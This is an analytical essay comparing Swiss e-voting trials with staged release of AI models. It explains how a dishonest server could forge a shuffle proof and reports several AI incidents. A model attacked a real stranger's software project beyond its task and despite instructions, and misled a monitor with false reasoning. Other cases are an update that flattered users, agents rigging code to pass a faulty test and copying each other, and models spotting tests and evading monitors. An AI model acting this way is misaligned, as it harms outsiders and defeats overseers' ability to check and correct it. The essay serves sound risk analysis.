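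The maintainer was neither an Anthropic customer nor a participant in the test. The institute meant no harm and had asked only for the solution to an exercise. Vetting the user therefore gave no protection, because the model made the dangerous decisions.

The runs weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Adding up the effects of individual runs would miss this. Ballots have no similar effect, because one person's vote doesn't make the next person's vote count for more.

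Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added increasing evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. In a harsher version, they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

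Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently carried out attacks that they described as harmful when asked. A developer can't establish how much damage a model might do on a user's behalf just by asking it which actions are acceptable.

These results may not apply directly to ordinary customers. UK AISI observed few events, under conditions that the public doesn't get, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. But the first users of a restricted model often work under the conditions most like the test. The institute could switch off the safeguards because it was a trusted partner, and Anthropic's vetted partners likewise got a less restricted model than the public did. The possible harm per user may therefore be greatest in the smallest group, whereas in a Swiss trial it is one vote regardless of the trial's size.

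The number of people using a model is a poor guide to how many others they might affect, because a single run can reach many outsiders. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Scanning a computer usually does it no damage, so the 9,000 targets shouldn't be counted as victims.

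### Whether limits on use can replace the one-vote rule

A developer could accept all this and reply that it can limit each user's effect directly. It can restrict how much they use the model, block dangerous subjects, check who they are and monitor what they do. If these controls worked well enough, they would supply the missing h, and limiting the number of users would be useful again.

Rate limits most resemble a one-vote rule, because they are numerical and apply to each account. But they limit the amount of work a model does, and the consequences of that work vary enormously. One request may uncover a flaw in an operating system, while a thousand others may produce only dull emails. Customers can also usually buy more usage, whereas Swiss voters cannot buy a second vote. Nolan reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $50 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text)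 of output at launch. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 15 million words.

Blocking subjects comes closer in one respect, because it can prevent a type of harm altogether rather than slow it down. But the filter has to detect the harm, and an attacker can split a suspicious task into pieces that look harmless. Filters also don't limit the riskiest work when a developer removes them for trusted users.

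The Swiss counterpart to identity checks is the set of personal codes that each voter receives by post. A canton sends one set to each person on its register of eligible voters. An AI developer has no such register. One person may open several accounts, and thousands of employees may share one company's access. The forum's members got in through someone with a legitimate connection to a contractor, so checking the partner companies' identities wouldn't have kept them out.

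Monitoring limits harm only if somebody notices in time. Anthropic has extended automated misuse monitoring to business customers who don't want the company to keep their data, through a system that combines it with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). In the July test, the unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July and general security monitoring caught it on the 28th. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the model had by then been contacting strangers for up to three days.

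A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cited Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which concluded that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model had reasoned its way to a false justification.

These controls are all worth having, and together they probably prevent a great deal of harm. But none of them sets a known limit on the harm one user can cause, so a developer cannot calculate a reliable maximum for the total harm from the number of users.

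The one-vote rule also restrains only voters. An attacker who breaks into the system might alter every vote in the electronic ballot box, so the total number of votes there limits what the attacker can do. An AI developer who wants a similar limit should therefore focus less on how many people use a model and more on what the model can access. A model without an internet connection can't send code to a stranger's project, however it behaves.

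UK AISI drew much the same lesson, and now requires a positive justification for internet access in its tests. This kind of limit works only if someone sets it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, including one the company found later, in which a misconfiguration gave its models internet access they were not supposed to have. The limit is also expensive, because much of what customers pay for is a model's ability to act on real systems.

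### Fifteen years and nine weeks

In February 2019, in the fifteenth year of the trials, just under 2.5% of voters living in Switzerland were entitled to vote online, which the Swiss Federal Chancellery gives as the highest share up to the 2022 reform. Mythos-class models, by contrast, went from vetted access to general release in nine weeks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

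The public received a restricted model, but at first had it only briefly. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide within days because of a US export control order, iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to the Preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

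The Swiss figure leaves out voters abroad. It was low because most cantons offered e-voting to few residents or to none, not because of federal limits. E-voting never came near the national limit of 10%. There were also fewer than sixty federal voting days in fifteen years. Glasswing's partners could use their model every day, so they may have gained more experience in nine weeks than the Swiss did in several years.

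Switzerland's slow introduction of e-voting did harm, because each year without it some citizens overseas received their papers too late to vote. Even D'Souza, who lost a vote to the failure in Basel, called e-voting "an important connection" because of postal delays.

The trials were also expensive for the few cantons that took part. Before the trials resumed, the cantons estimated that the medium- and long-term security measures would add 0.9 to 1.1 million francs a year to their operating costs. Spread over the 222,000 people entitled to vote online in November 2026, that is four to five francs each. If the whole electorate had access and the cost stayed the same, it would be less than 20 centimes each. The Swiss Federal Chancellery expected a few cantons to carry the costs for a long time and argued that the national government should contribute more.

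Delay could do even more harm with AI. If Anthropic had followed a timetable like Switzerland's, it would still have been choosing its first few users when the competitors it expected within a year released their models to everyone.

Defenders of Switzerland's gradual rollout, whose principle had always been "security before speed", can point to what happened in 2019. When researchers found the flaws in Swiss Post's new system, almost all residents were still voting by post or in person, so the country could do without e-voting at short notice. Basel-Stadt's failure also supports their view. The canton had been planning to admit more residents later in 2026, and if it had done so before the failure, many more votes could have been lost.

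Both examples are better evidence for keeping a trial small than for keeping it slow. Outsiders with access to the source code found the flaws of 2019, which neither time alone nor official evaluations and certification had exposed. A developer might therefore learn more from nine weeks of determined outside scrutiny than from several uneventful years with friendly users.

But scrutiny also takes time. UK AISI discovered the behaviour of Mythos 5 on 28 July, seven weeks after the general release of Fable 5. It published its findings on the model's part in the incident on 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Investigating that one incident took more than twelve weeks, longer than Anthropic's entire stage between vetted access and general release.

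## What a small trial can show about a large one

A canton can test an e-voting system by using it in real ballots and seeing whether anything goes wrong, or by asking experts to try to break it. For the first fifteen years the Swiss relied mainly on ordinary use and official certification. Then Swiss Post published the source code of its system, and outside researchers found serious flaws within weeks. The third premise, that a small trial shows how a large one would go, therefore depends heavily on whether anyone was trying to make the trial fail.

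### What 300 quiet trials would prove

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit very close to 3/n. For 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

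Even if all of Switzerland's 300-odd trials had gone perfectly, the record would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. If Basel-Stadt's lost votes count as one failure, though of handling rather than software, that limit rises to about 1.6%.

This calculation gives too low a limit, because the trials weren't independent. Cantons that vote on the same Sunday with the same software are exposed to the same faults, so ten of them are closer to one trial than to ten. If each federal voting day counts as one trial, there were fewer than sixty up to 2019, and the upper limit on the failure rate is at least 5% per voting day. With four voting days a year, a 5% rate would mean a nearly one in five chance of a failure each year. The true rate may well have been far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

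The formula cannot estimate the risk of a deliberate attack, because it assumes that failures happen at random, whereas an attacker chooses when to act. While fewer than 2.5% of resident voters could vote online, altering their votes would rarely have changed a national result, and an attempt might have exposed the method. A patient attacker would have waited until enough people voted online to affect results, and the trial record would have looked the same as if there were no attacker.

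A trial with no reported problems is also reassuring only if someone would have noticed a problem. During a 2015 state election in New South Wales, Australia, researchers found flaws in iVote, the state's online voting system, that would have let an attacker expose votes, replace them and bypass verification. The system had undergone years of planning and a security assessment before the election. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) concluded that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but that exploitation could not be adequately ruled out.

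### How to fake an honest shuffle

Swiss Post's new system, built with the software company Scytl, was supposed to remove that doubt through complete verifiability. Swiss Post released the source code in February 2019 and held a public attack test from 25 February to 24 March. On 12 March, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that the system could produce a valid-looking proof for altered votes. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had independently found the same problem.

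The flaw was in the step that keeps votes secret. Before decryption, several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the votes so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A dishonest operator could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server must prove mathematically that the votes coming out are the ones that went in, without revealing how it reordered them.

The proof depends on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number in advance without revealing it, and can't change it later. To commit to a number a, it picks a random number r and publishes Hʳ × Gᵃ, where H and G are public numbers. (All of this happens in a form of arithmetic that makes it practically impossible to work backwards to the exponents.)

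The commitment is binding only if nobody knows how G and H are related. Suppose the operator knows a number e, which cryptographers call a trapdoor, such that G = Hᵉ. The published value is then H raised to the power r + ea, and many combinations of r and a give the same total. If e is 5, an operator who committed to a = 2 with r = 10 can later claim that a was 3 and r was 5, because both total 20.

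In the Swiss code, each server generated its own public numbers by raising a known base to random powers. Anyone who kept those powers could work out the trapdoor. The only safeguard was that the software was supposed to erase them, and auditors could not check whether it had.

Lewis and colleagues published working examples with four votes, for candidates whose code numbers were 2, 2, 3 and 7. Candidate 2 leads until a dishonest server changes the second vote from 2 to 3, which makes candidate 3 the winner. The server still gets its proof accepted. This description leaves out the reordering, which makes no difference to the trick.

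1. It commits to the order in which it has shuffled the votes.
2. It receives a random challenge number x and commits to a weight for each vote: x, x², x³ and x⁴. If x were 10, the weights would be 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.
3. The first check tests whether these weights fit the order in step 1. The server answers honestly and passes.
4. The second check raises every vote to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The product must be the same for the votes going in and the votes coming out. Here the server uses the trapdoor to treat its commitment as if it had contained different weights.

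| Position | Vote going in | Vote coming out | Weight used in the first check | Weight used in the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The product of the votes going in is 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ × 3¹⁰⁰⁰ × 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Among the votes coming out, the forged vote has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the product, and the remaining vote for candidate 2 has a weight of 110. Their product is 2¹¹⁰ × 3¹⁰⁰⁰ × 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is the same number. With the correct weights, the products would have differed and the auditors would have caught the change.

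The real check works on encrypted votes, so in this version of the attack the attacker also needs the random numbers used to encrypt the votes it alters. It could get them by infecting voters' computers, a threat the system was explicitly meant to withstand. Lewis and colleagues described another version, for the last server in the sequence, that didn't need those numbers but worked only if the ballot options were coded in a certain way.

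To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control one of the servers or its software. But the proof was meant to protect the vote against dishonest insiders, and the Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) acknowledged that the system didn't meet the legal requirements.

Scytl had a formal mathematical proof that its system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error. But the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, so it could not have revealed that the shuffle was unsound.

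### The flaw in the system already in use

On 12 March the Chancellery could still say that the flaw did not affect the older Swiss Post system, which four cantons were using, because the flaw allowed universal verification to be faked and the older system did not have that feature. Seventeen days later the Federal Chancellery (2019) announced another flaw, which did affect the older system.

The flaw was in a shortcut the software used to produce proofs. In the classic form, an examiner asks an unpredictable question that only someone telling the truth can reliably answer. Voting software replaces the examiner with a formula that calculates the question from the claim and the prover's opening numbers. The Swiss code left part of the claim out of the formula, so a cheat could work out an answer first and then choose a claim to fit it.

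In *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019), Lewis and colleagues forged proofs of decryption. A dishonest server could turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count, and the formal verification would still succeed. The nonsense votes would probably look suspicious, but officials would struggle to work out what had happened without breaking the secrecy of some votes.

A follow-up by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that essentially the same attack worked from the voter's side. Individual verifiability was meant to rule out undetected tampering with a vote, but manipulated software on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote with a false proof that it matched the voter's choice. The voter would get back the right codes, compare them with the paper card and conclude that the vote had arrived safely, even though it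 would be unreadable at the count.

Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau were using the affected system. Cantons had used this version since 2016, and it was certified for up to half of their voters, according to *How not to prove your election outcome*, a later paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues that combined the findings. Swiss Post kept the system out of the May ballot, but the six cantons using Geneva's system could go ahead because it didn't have the flaw. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated votes in earlier ballots. This is somewhat reassuring because the attack leaves unreadable votes behind.

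The trials could not have exposed the false shuffle, because no canton had yet used the new system in a ballot. About three years of trials did not expose the false codes either, and normal operation would not have, because the fault mattered only if somebody exploited it. Lewis and colleagues found critical faults in both main parts of the verification in a few weeks, spending a small fraction of their time on it and reading only a small part of the code.

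The official attack test did little better than the trials. It led to 16 accepted reports, all about departures from good practice and none about a major risk. The important discoveries came from people reading the code. Lewis and colleagues hadn't enrolled in the test, whose terms restricted publication for 45 days after the last contact about a flaw. They worked from a copy of the code circulating online, then agreed a publication timetable with the Chancellery and Swiss Post.

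New South Wales was again using online voting that March, with software that apparently shared much of its code with the Swiss system. At least one of the flaws published about the Swiss system was also found in the New South Wales software while the election was running. The state's code wasn't public, so the discovery depended on a Swiss rule requiring publication.

### How Switzerland examines the system now

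The Swiss Federal Chancellery wrote in its explanatory report on the new rules that the old requirements for reviewing systems "have not been effective". Under the old rules, a canton or the system's operator commissioned the certification and then presented it to the government. The Chancellery now commissions most examinations itself, and the examiners must be independent of whoever they examine.

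The Federal Chancellery began by hiring some of the critics. Its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists reports by Teague and Pereira, by Haenni's group at the Bern University of Applied Sciences, and by the company Oneconsult, which examined Swiss Post's operational security.

Regular examinations of the rebuilt system started in July 2021. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, they cover the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and operations at Swiss Post and the cantons, and resistance to attack. The Chancellery published ten rounds of reports between April 2022 and May 2026. The law also requires new examinations when the system changes.

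At first, the review raised problems faster than it settled them. In March 2022, *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, by Haines, Pereira and Teague, praised the much clearer documentation and explained that it had exposed many old problems that nobody could see before. *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, by Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, showed that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how voters of their choice had voted, even when the required number of authorities acted honestly. The cantons hadn't started using the system, so this flaw harmed no voters.

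Haenni, Koenig and Locher (2026), in *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System*, reported 27 new issues from the second half of 2025. Swiss Post had fixed three, planned to deal with 11 and had replied to the other 13 without necessarily resolving them. Another 62 issues from the 2024 examination were still waiting for planned changes. Most of the unresolved issues are due to be fixed in the next major version. Swiss Post is redesigning the entire cryptographic protocol for that version, so some of the confidence earned in the current trials won't carry over to it.

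The Chancellery also pays professionals to attack the system. In March 2026 a team spent 15 working days on it with full access to the code. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) reports one low-risk flaw, which would have let a dishonest operator of one election computer run commands on it and perhaps block individual voting cards. The team failed to compromise the secrecy or integrity of votes. It did not try to deceive staff or overload the system, so the result doesn't cover those attacks.

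The public can also read the code, and Swiss Post pays for confirmed flaws. Dauner (2026) reported in *Ensuring greater security* that rewards go up to 230,000 euros, and that by July 2026 the company had paid about 246,000 euros in total and no one had found a critical flaw.

The latest public attack test ran from 6 to 24 July 2026, on a copy of the system. For the first time, Swiss Post switched off some of the network protection for registered testers so that they could get at the layers behind it. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, gave these results:

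| | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses that connected | 5,479, from 107 countries (2,600 from 54 countries in 2025) |
| Testers with extended access | 20 |
| Reports received | 85 |
| Reports confirmed | 6 (one high, one medium, four low severity) |
| Rewards paid | About 38,000 francs |

The most serious finding could have made the voting server unavailable but didn't endanger votes already cast. Swiss Post's own staff decided which of the 85 reports counted, according to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026). The number of addresses is a poor measure of effort, since one person may use several and some visitors probably stayed only a few minutes. In 2019, a similar test missed flaws that people found by reading the code.

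Still, this is much better evidence than a ballot with no reported problems, particularly when combined with years of independent code review. It also doesn't depend on the size of the trial, since a faulty proof is just as faulty with ten voters as with a million. What examiners learn about the proof before the first ballot therefore applies to every later stage. Real voters are needed to test other things, such as whether people understand the codes on their cards or whether officials can follow the procedure under pressure.

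### Rare failures at scale

AI developers can't directly copy the most successful part of the Swiss approach. Nobody can yet deduce everything a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, so most of the evidence has to come from running it. That makes the statistics of trials in which nothing goes wrong important again.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 10 million queries. A developer who runs a million test queries has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. In a billion queries it will happen about 100 times. A million queries without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in a million, so a billion queries could still produce up to 3,000 failures. The developer would need about 30 million queries without a failure to rule out rates above one in 10 million.

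A small test can reveal more if it measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model doesn't always answer the same query in the same way, so two queries may both get a refusal in a test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. In most of their experiments, the researchers calculated this likelihood from the probabilities the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can reveal chances far too small to observe by asking repeatedly.

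They then looked at how the success rate of the worst query rises with the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. Increasing the number of queries tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed once in 10² attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in 10. The developer can thus use 1,000 queries that almost never succeed to predict that a set of 100,000 will include one that often does.

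The method converts the probabilities for the test's ten highest-risk queries to a suitable scale, fits a straight line to them, and extends the line. Jones and colleagues tried it on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous mistake, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

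A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than no forecast. The largest simulated release in these misuse experiments was 90,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model receives. More seriously, the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers do. A developer can therefore use the method to estimate the effect of more queries of the same kind, but not to anticipate a new kind of user or a new trick.

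### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI had a failure that was far from rare. It updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update in a small trial, comparing users' reactions through measures such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and the automated tests than to the testers' impressions, and released the update. Its *Expanding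 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger trial of the same design would probably have made things worse. People tend to like flattery, so ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of that preference and more confidence in the wrong conclusion. The 3/n rule assumes that people recognise a failure when they see one, but users in this trial gave the failure a thumbs-up. OpenAI suspected that such ratings had helped cause the problem, because it had added them to the signals used in training.

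Among other remedies, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to experts' impressions, and let such concerns block a release even when users' ratings are good. It also planned an early phase in which users could volunteer direct feedback. This might produce better feedback than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, although volunteers are not typical users.

### Agents that copy each other

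The calculations so far also assume that each use of a model is independent of the others. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own and may work in teams. If agents influence one another, the failure rate measured in a trial with a few agents may not apply to many.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems. One of the automatic tests of the agents' code was faulty. Agents could stay honest by reporting the fault, or by handing in correct code and accepting that it would fail that test. They cheated if they wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, against their instructions.

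Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted and whether it had been accepted. In the first round 33% cheated, although the file was still empty and gave them nobody to imitate. A further experiment showed that the cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, a promise to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A developer who tested the agents without that sentence and released them with it would have underestimated cheating by a factor of about six.

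Imitation had a large effect of its own. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No number of tests on isolated agents would have revealed this effect, because those agents had no others to imitate.

The problems were deliberately tempting, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for everyday work. But the results do show that a trial has to resemble later use in how the agents are connected and instructed, as well as in their tasks. Ballots don't influence one another as connected agents can, so in this respect a small e-voting trial represents a large one better than a small AI trial does.

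### Models that recognise a test

Swiss rules require a published document confirming that the system runs the same source code that examiners can inspect. An AI developer can give a similar assurance that testers and customers have the same model. But that model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

This problem seems to be getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). When UK AISI replayed its July incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes it hard to know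 how much of the improvement would remain in a situation they believed was real.

If a model recognises a test, that doesn't prove it behaves well only because it is being tested. Mythos 5 kept attacking in simulation even after the notes made clear that the target was a real person. But test recognition weakens hostile examination, which was the strongest source of evidence in the Swiss case, and adding more tests of the same sort doesn't fix this. Real use by a small group is harder to mistake for a test, which is perhaps the best argument for having such a stage.

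### What vetted access did reveal

Defenders of staged release can fairly reply that vetted access has led to new discoveries. Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about two months, and UK AISI learned through its trusted access that Mythos 5 would attack a stranger's project.

A single case is enough to prove that a model can do something, while proving that it never does takes an enormous number of clean results. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, thirteen independent runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The demanding conditions of the test mattered more than the number of runs. A far larger group using the model for emails and homework questions might not have seen this behaviour even after weeks.

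A small trial can be very good at revealing dangers and still be poor evidence that there are none. The partners' findings were little help in predicting whether the public version would flatter its users or how a thousand copies would behave together.

Unlike the Swiss examiners, the partners joined to repair their own software and depended on Anthropic for access. Haenni's group works for the Chancellery, looks for faults in Swiss Post's system itself, and can expect its report to appear on a government website even when it lists 27 new problems.

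## Conditions for moving to the next stage

Once people have invested in the next stage, they are tempted to accept almost any evidence as good enough to start it. The fourth premise, that growth depends on conditions fixed in advance, is meant to guard against this.

Conditions for moving to the next stage combine three kinds of rule: a limit on how many people may use a system, a limit on what the system can do, and a minimum standard for its safeguards. Switzerland has tied the number of users to safeguards, whereas AI developers mostly tie safeguards to capability, regardless of the number of users.

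### The ladder of 2014

In 2014 the Swiss government changed its rules so that a canton could admit more voters only after its votes had become easier to check. That October, the Federal Chancellery explained in SwissCommunity's *Electronic voting* (2014) that all the participating cantons would introduce individual verifiability in March 2015, and that each could then apply for a higher voter limit. Complete verifiability would follow in 2016, and a canton that had it could ask the Federal Council to abolish its limit. The Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), the final report of a joint federal and cantonal committee, also gives the national limits.

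| Safeguard | Limit for a canton's electorate | Limit for the national electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 30% | 10% |
| Individual verifiability | 50% | 30% |
| Complete verifiability | None | None |
| Complete verifiability, since July 2022 | 30% | 10% |

Voters abroad didn't count towards any of these limits. Cantons that wanted to go above 30% or 50% also faced stricter examinations.

The steps make sense because an attacker could do more damage as the share of votes cast online grows. If 10% of votes were cast online, an attacker who altered all of them could turn a tie into a reported result of 60% to 40%. At 30%, the reported result could be 80% to 20%. At 50%, it could be unanimous, so no margin would be wide enough to be safe, and people would need some other way to detect the attack.

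On paper, this is almost exactly what the fourth premise requires. Cantons knew the requirements years ahead, and these became stricter as the possible damage grew. But the Swiss Federal Chancellery confirmed in its explanatory report on the 2022 rules that no canton had met the requirements for admitting more than 30% of its electorate. Swiss Post's older system was certified for up to half of a canton's voters, but the canton's own operations also had to comply, which may be why the certificate wasn't enough.

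In 2019, researchers showed that manipulated software could fake the individual verification that the certificate depended on. A canton that had moved up to 50% would have formally met the condition without having the protection. Setting a condition in advance doesn't help much if the people who check it can't tell whether the required protection works.

Glarus, one of the smallest cantons, had a simpler condition. It planned to introduce e-voting for about 600 voters abroad in March 2015 and to decide how to proceed after five trials. The consortium whose system it used held its last trials that June, so Glarus could have held trials in at most two federal ballots.

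### Better safeguards, same limit

The 2022 reform requires complete verifiability from every canton, however few voters it allows to vote online. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* requires auditors to check the proof of a correct count with equipment isolated from the rest of the system, in a procedure that others can observe. People who didn't vote online can also ask for proof that nobody cast an online vote with their codes.

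Under the old staged limits, a system this good would have qualified for unlimited use. The government instead kept the lowest limit, mainly to make clear that e-voting was still a trial. The committee's report also mentions gaining experience with the new systems and building trust.

Most of the experts the committee consulted supported a limit as a way to reduce risk, but they disagreed about its effect on trust. About half thought that small trials would build acceptance over time. The others thought that a limit would make no difference to trust, or might even reduce it by suggesting that the system was unreliable. The committee concluded that the limit could strengthen trust, although its experts had not agreed on this.

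The Chancellery must regularly consider whether to change the limits, and cantons can ask it to do so. According to the explanatory report, it should consider current and planned use of e-voting, the political environment, the stability of the trials and public trust. None of these has a threshold. If the Chancellery favours a change, it asks the Federal Council to amend the ordinance. The committee's report adds that the limit may rise or disappear once the new systems have proved reliable in stable operation, but doesn't specify how many ballots that would take. It also says the limit will be reviewed as soon as it prevents a canton from doing something.

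Switzerland has therefore moved away from the fourth premise. It used to have a fixed condition for expanding the trials, which nobody met, and it now has a list of considerations that officials must weigh. There is a case for this change, because the old condition turned out to be badly tested and a list of technical requirements can easily omit whatever goes wrong next. A canton with perfect verifiability could still have lost its votes through a handling error, as Basel-Stadt did. But a canton that wants to admit 40% of its residents to online voting can no longer look up what it would have to show.

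The national limit of 10% of the electorate could also become a constraint. If several cantons each admit 30% of their voters, they reach the limit once they together contain a third of the country's voters. The government would then give cantons that already hold regular trials priority over newcomers, so the cantons that start first would have a lasting advantage.

### Five ballots without a problem

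Other conditions depend on a canton's record. Under Article 27a of the Swiss Confederation's ordinance, a canton applying for the first time can get a basic licence for at most five ballots. After at least five successive problem-free trials in federal ballots, the Federal Council may grant it a longer licence. In practice, these longer licences have lasted at most about two years. Elections to the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, need a special licence every time.

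The requirement of five problem-free ballots in a row is the clearest fixed condition the Swiss still have, but it is a weak test of reliability. A canton with an unacceptably high 10% chance of a serious failure at each ballot would still pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). By the 5% standard used for the 300 trials, five clean ballots rule out only failure rates above 45%. The ordinance's section on e-voting also doesn't define "problem-free", so officials have to decide whether a printing error or an hour's outage breaks the run.

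Five ballots show whether a canton can organise the work of printing the codes, answering voters' questions and running the count. They also force a delay. Graubünden took just over eleven months, from March 2024 to February 2025, to hold five federal ballots.

Article 27l requires independent examiners to assess a new system before its first use, again after any fundamental change to the system or how it is run, and otherwise at regular intervals. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* followed the release of version 1.4 and covered the infrastructure and organisation of the four cantons then using it. Another report with the same title covered Swiss Post. Examiners reassessed the company in full against 124 criteria, although they had already carried out a full audit, follow-up audits and an audit of changes there.

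According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023), the Chancellery may exempt a canton from individual requirements in exceptional cases if the canton can justify it. An exemption clause is probably unavoidable in a rulebook this detailed, but it leaves room for judgement even in the written conditions.

### Graubünden, from five communes to 48

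The eastern canton of Graubünden has gone through most of this sequence. According to the canton's *Erläuternder Bericht*, it let its voters abroad vote online from 2010 until June 2015, using the consortium's system. Its trials ended when the consortium's did.

In November 2023 the government licensed Graubünden to resume online voting until 8 March 2026 (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council authorises use of online voting in the canton of Graubünden* (2023)). The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Versuchsbedingungen für die elektronische Stimmabgabe an der Volksabstimmung vom 9. Februar 2025* (2024) lists nine ballots under this licence. A newcomer could have had only five, so the government evidently didn't regard Graubünden as one. It most likely counted the canton's earlier trials, even though they had used different software and involved only voters abroad. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and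 Thurgau, which also had earlier experience, each received eight ballots in 2023.

If so, the five-trial rule measures the canton's record rather than the software's. A canton that changes systems keeps its record, but the new system must pass its own examination.

Graubünden then expanded e-voting in small steps. In March 2024 it offered e-voting in five communes and applied to admit about 12,000 voters, Swissinfo reported. By May the planned number of resident voters was 16,889, or 12.33% of the canton's electorate (Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2024). In September more than 10% of voters in the pilot communes registered. The Swiss Times' *The canton of Graubünden is expanding e-voting to other municipalities* (2024) reported that the canton was satisfied with the results and had announced that seven more communes would join in 2025. The Federal Council renewed the licence until June 2027.

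After Basel-Stadt's failure, the Swiss Federal Chancellery authorised Graubünden's June 2026 ballot, judging a repeat very unlikely. The largest expansion so far will add 20 communes in February 2027, bringing the total to 48.

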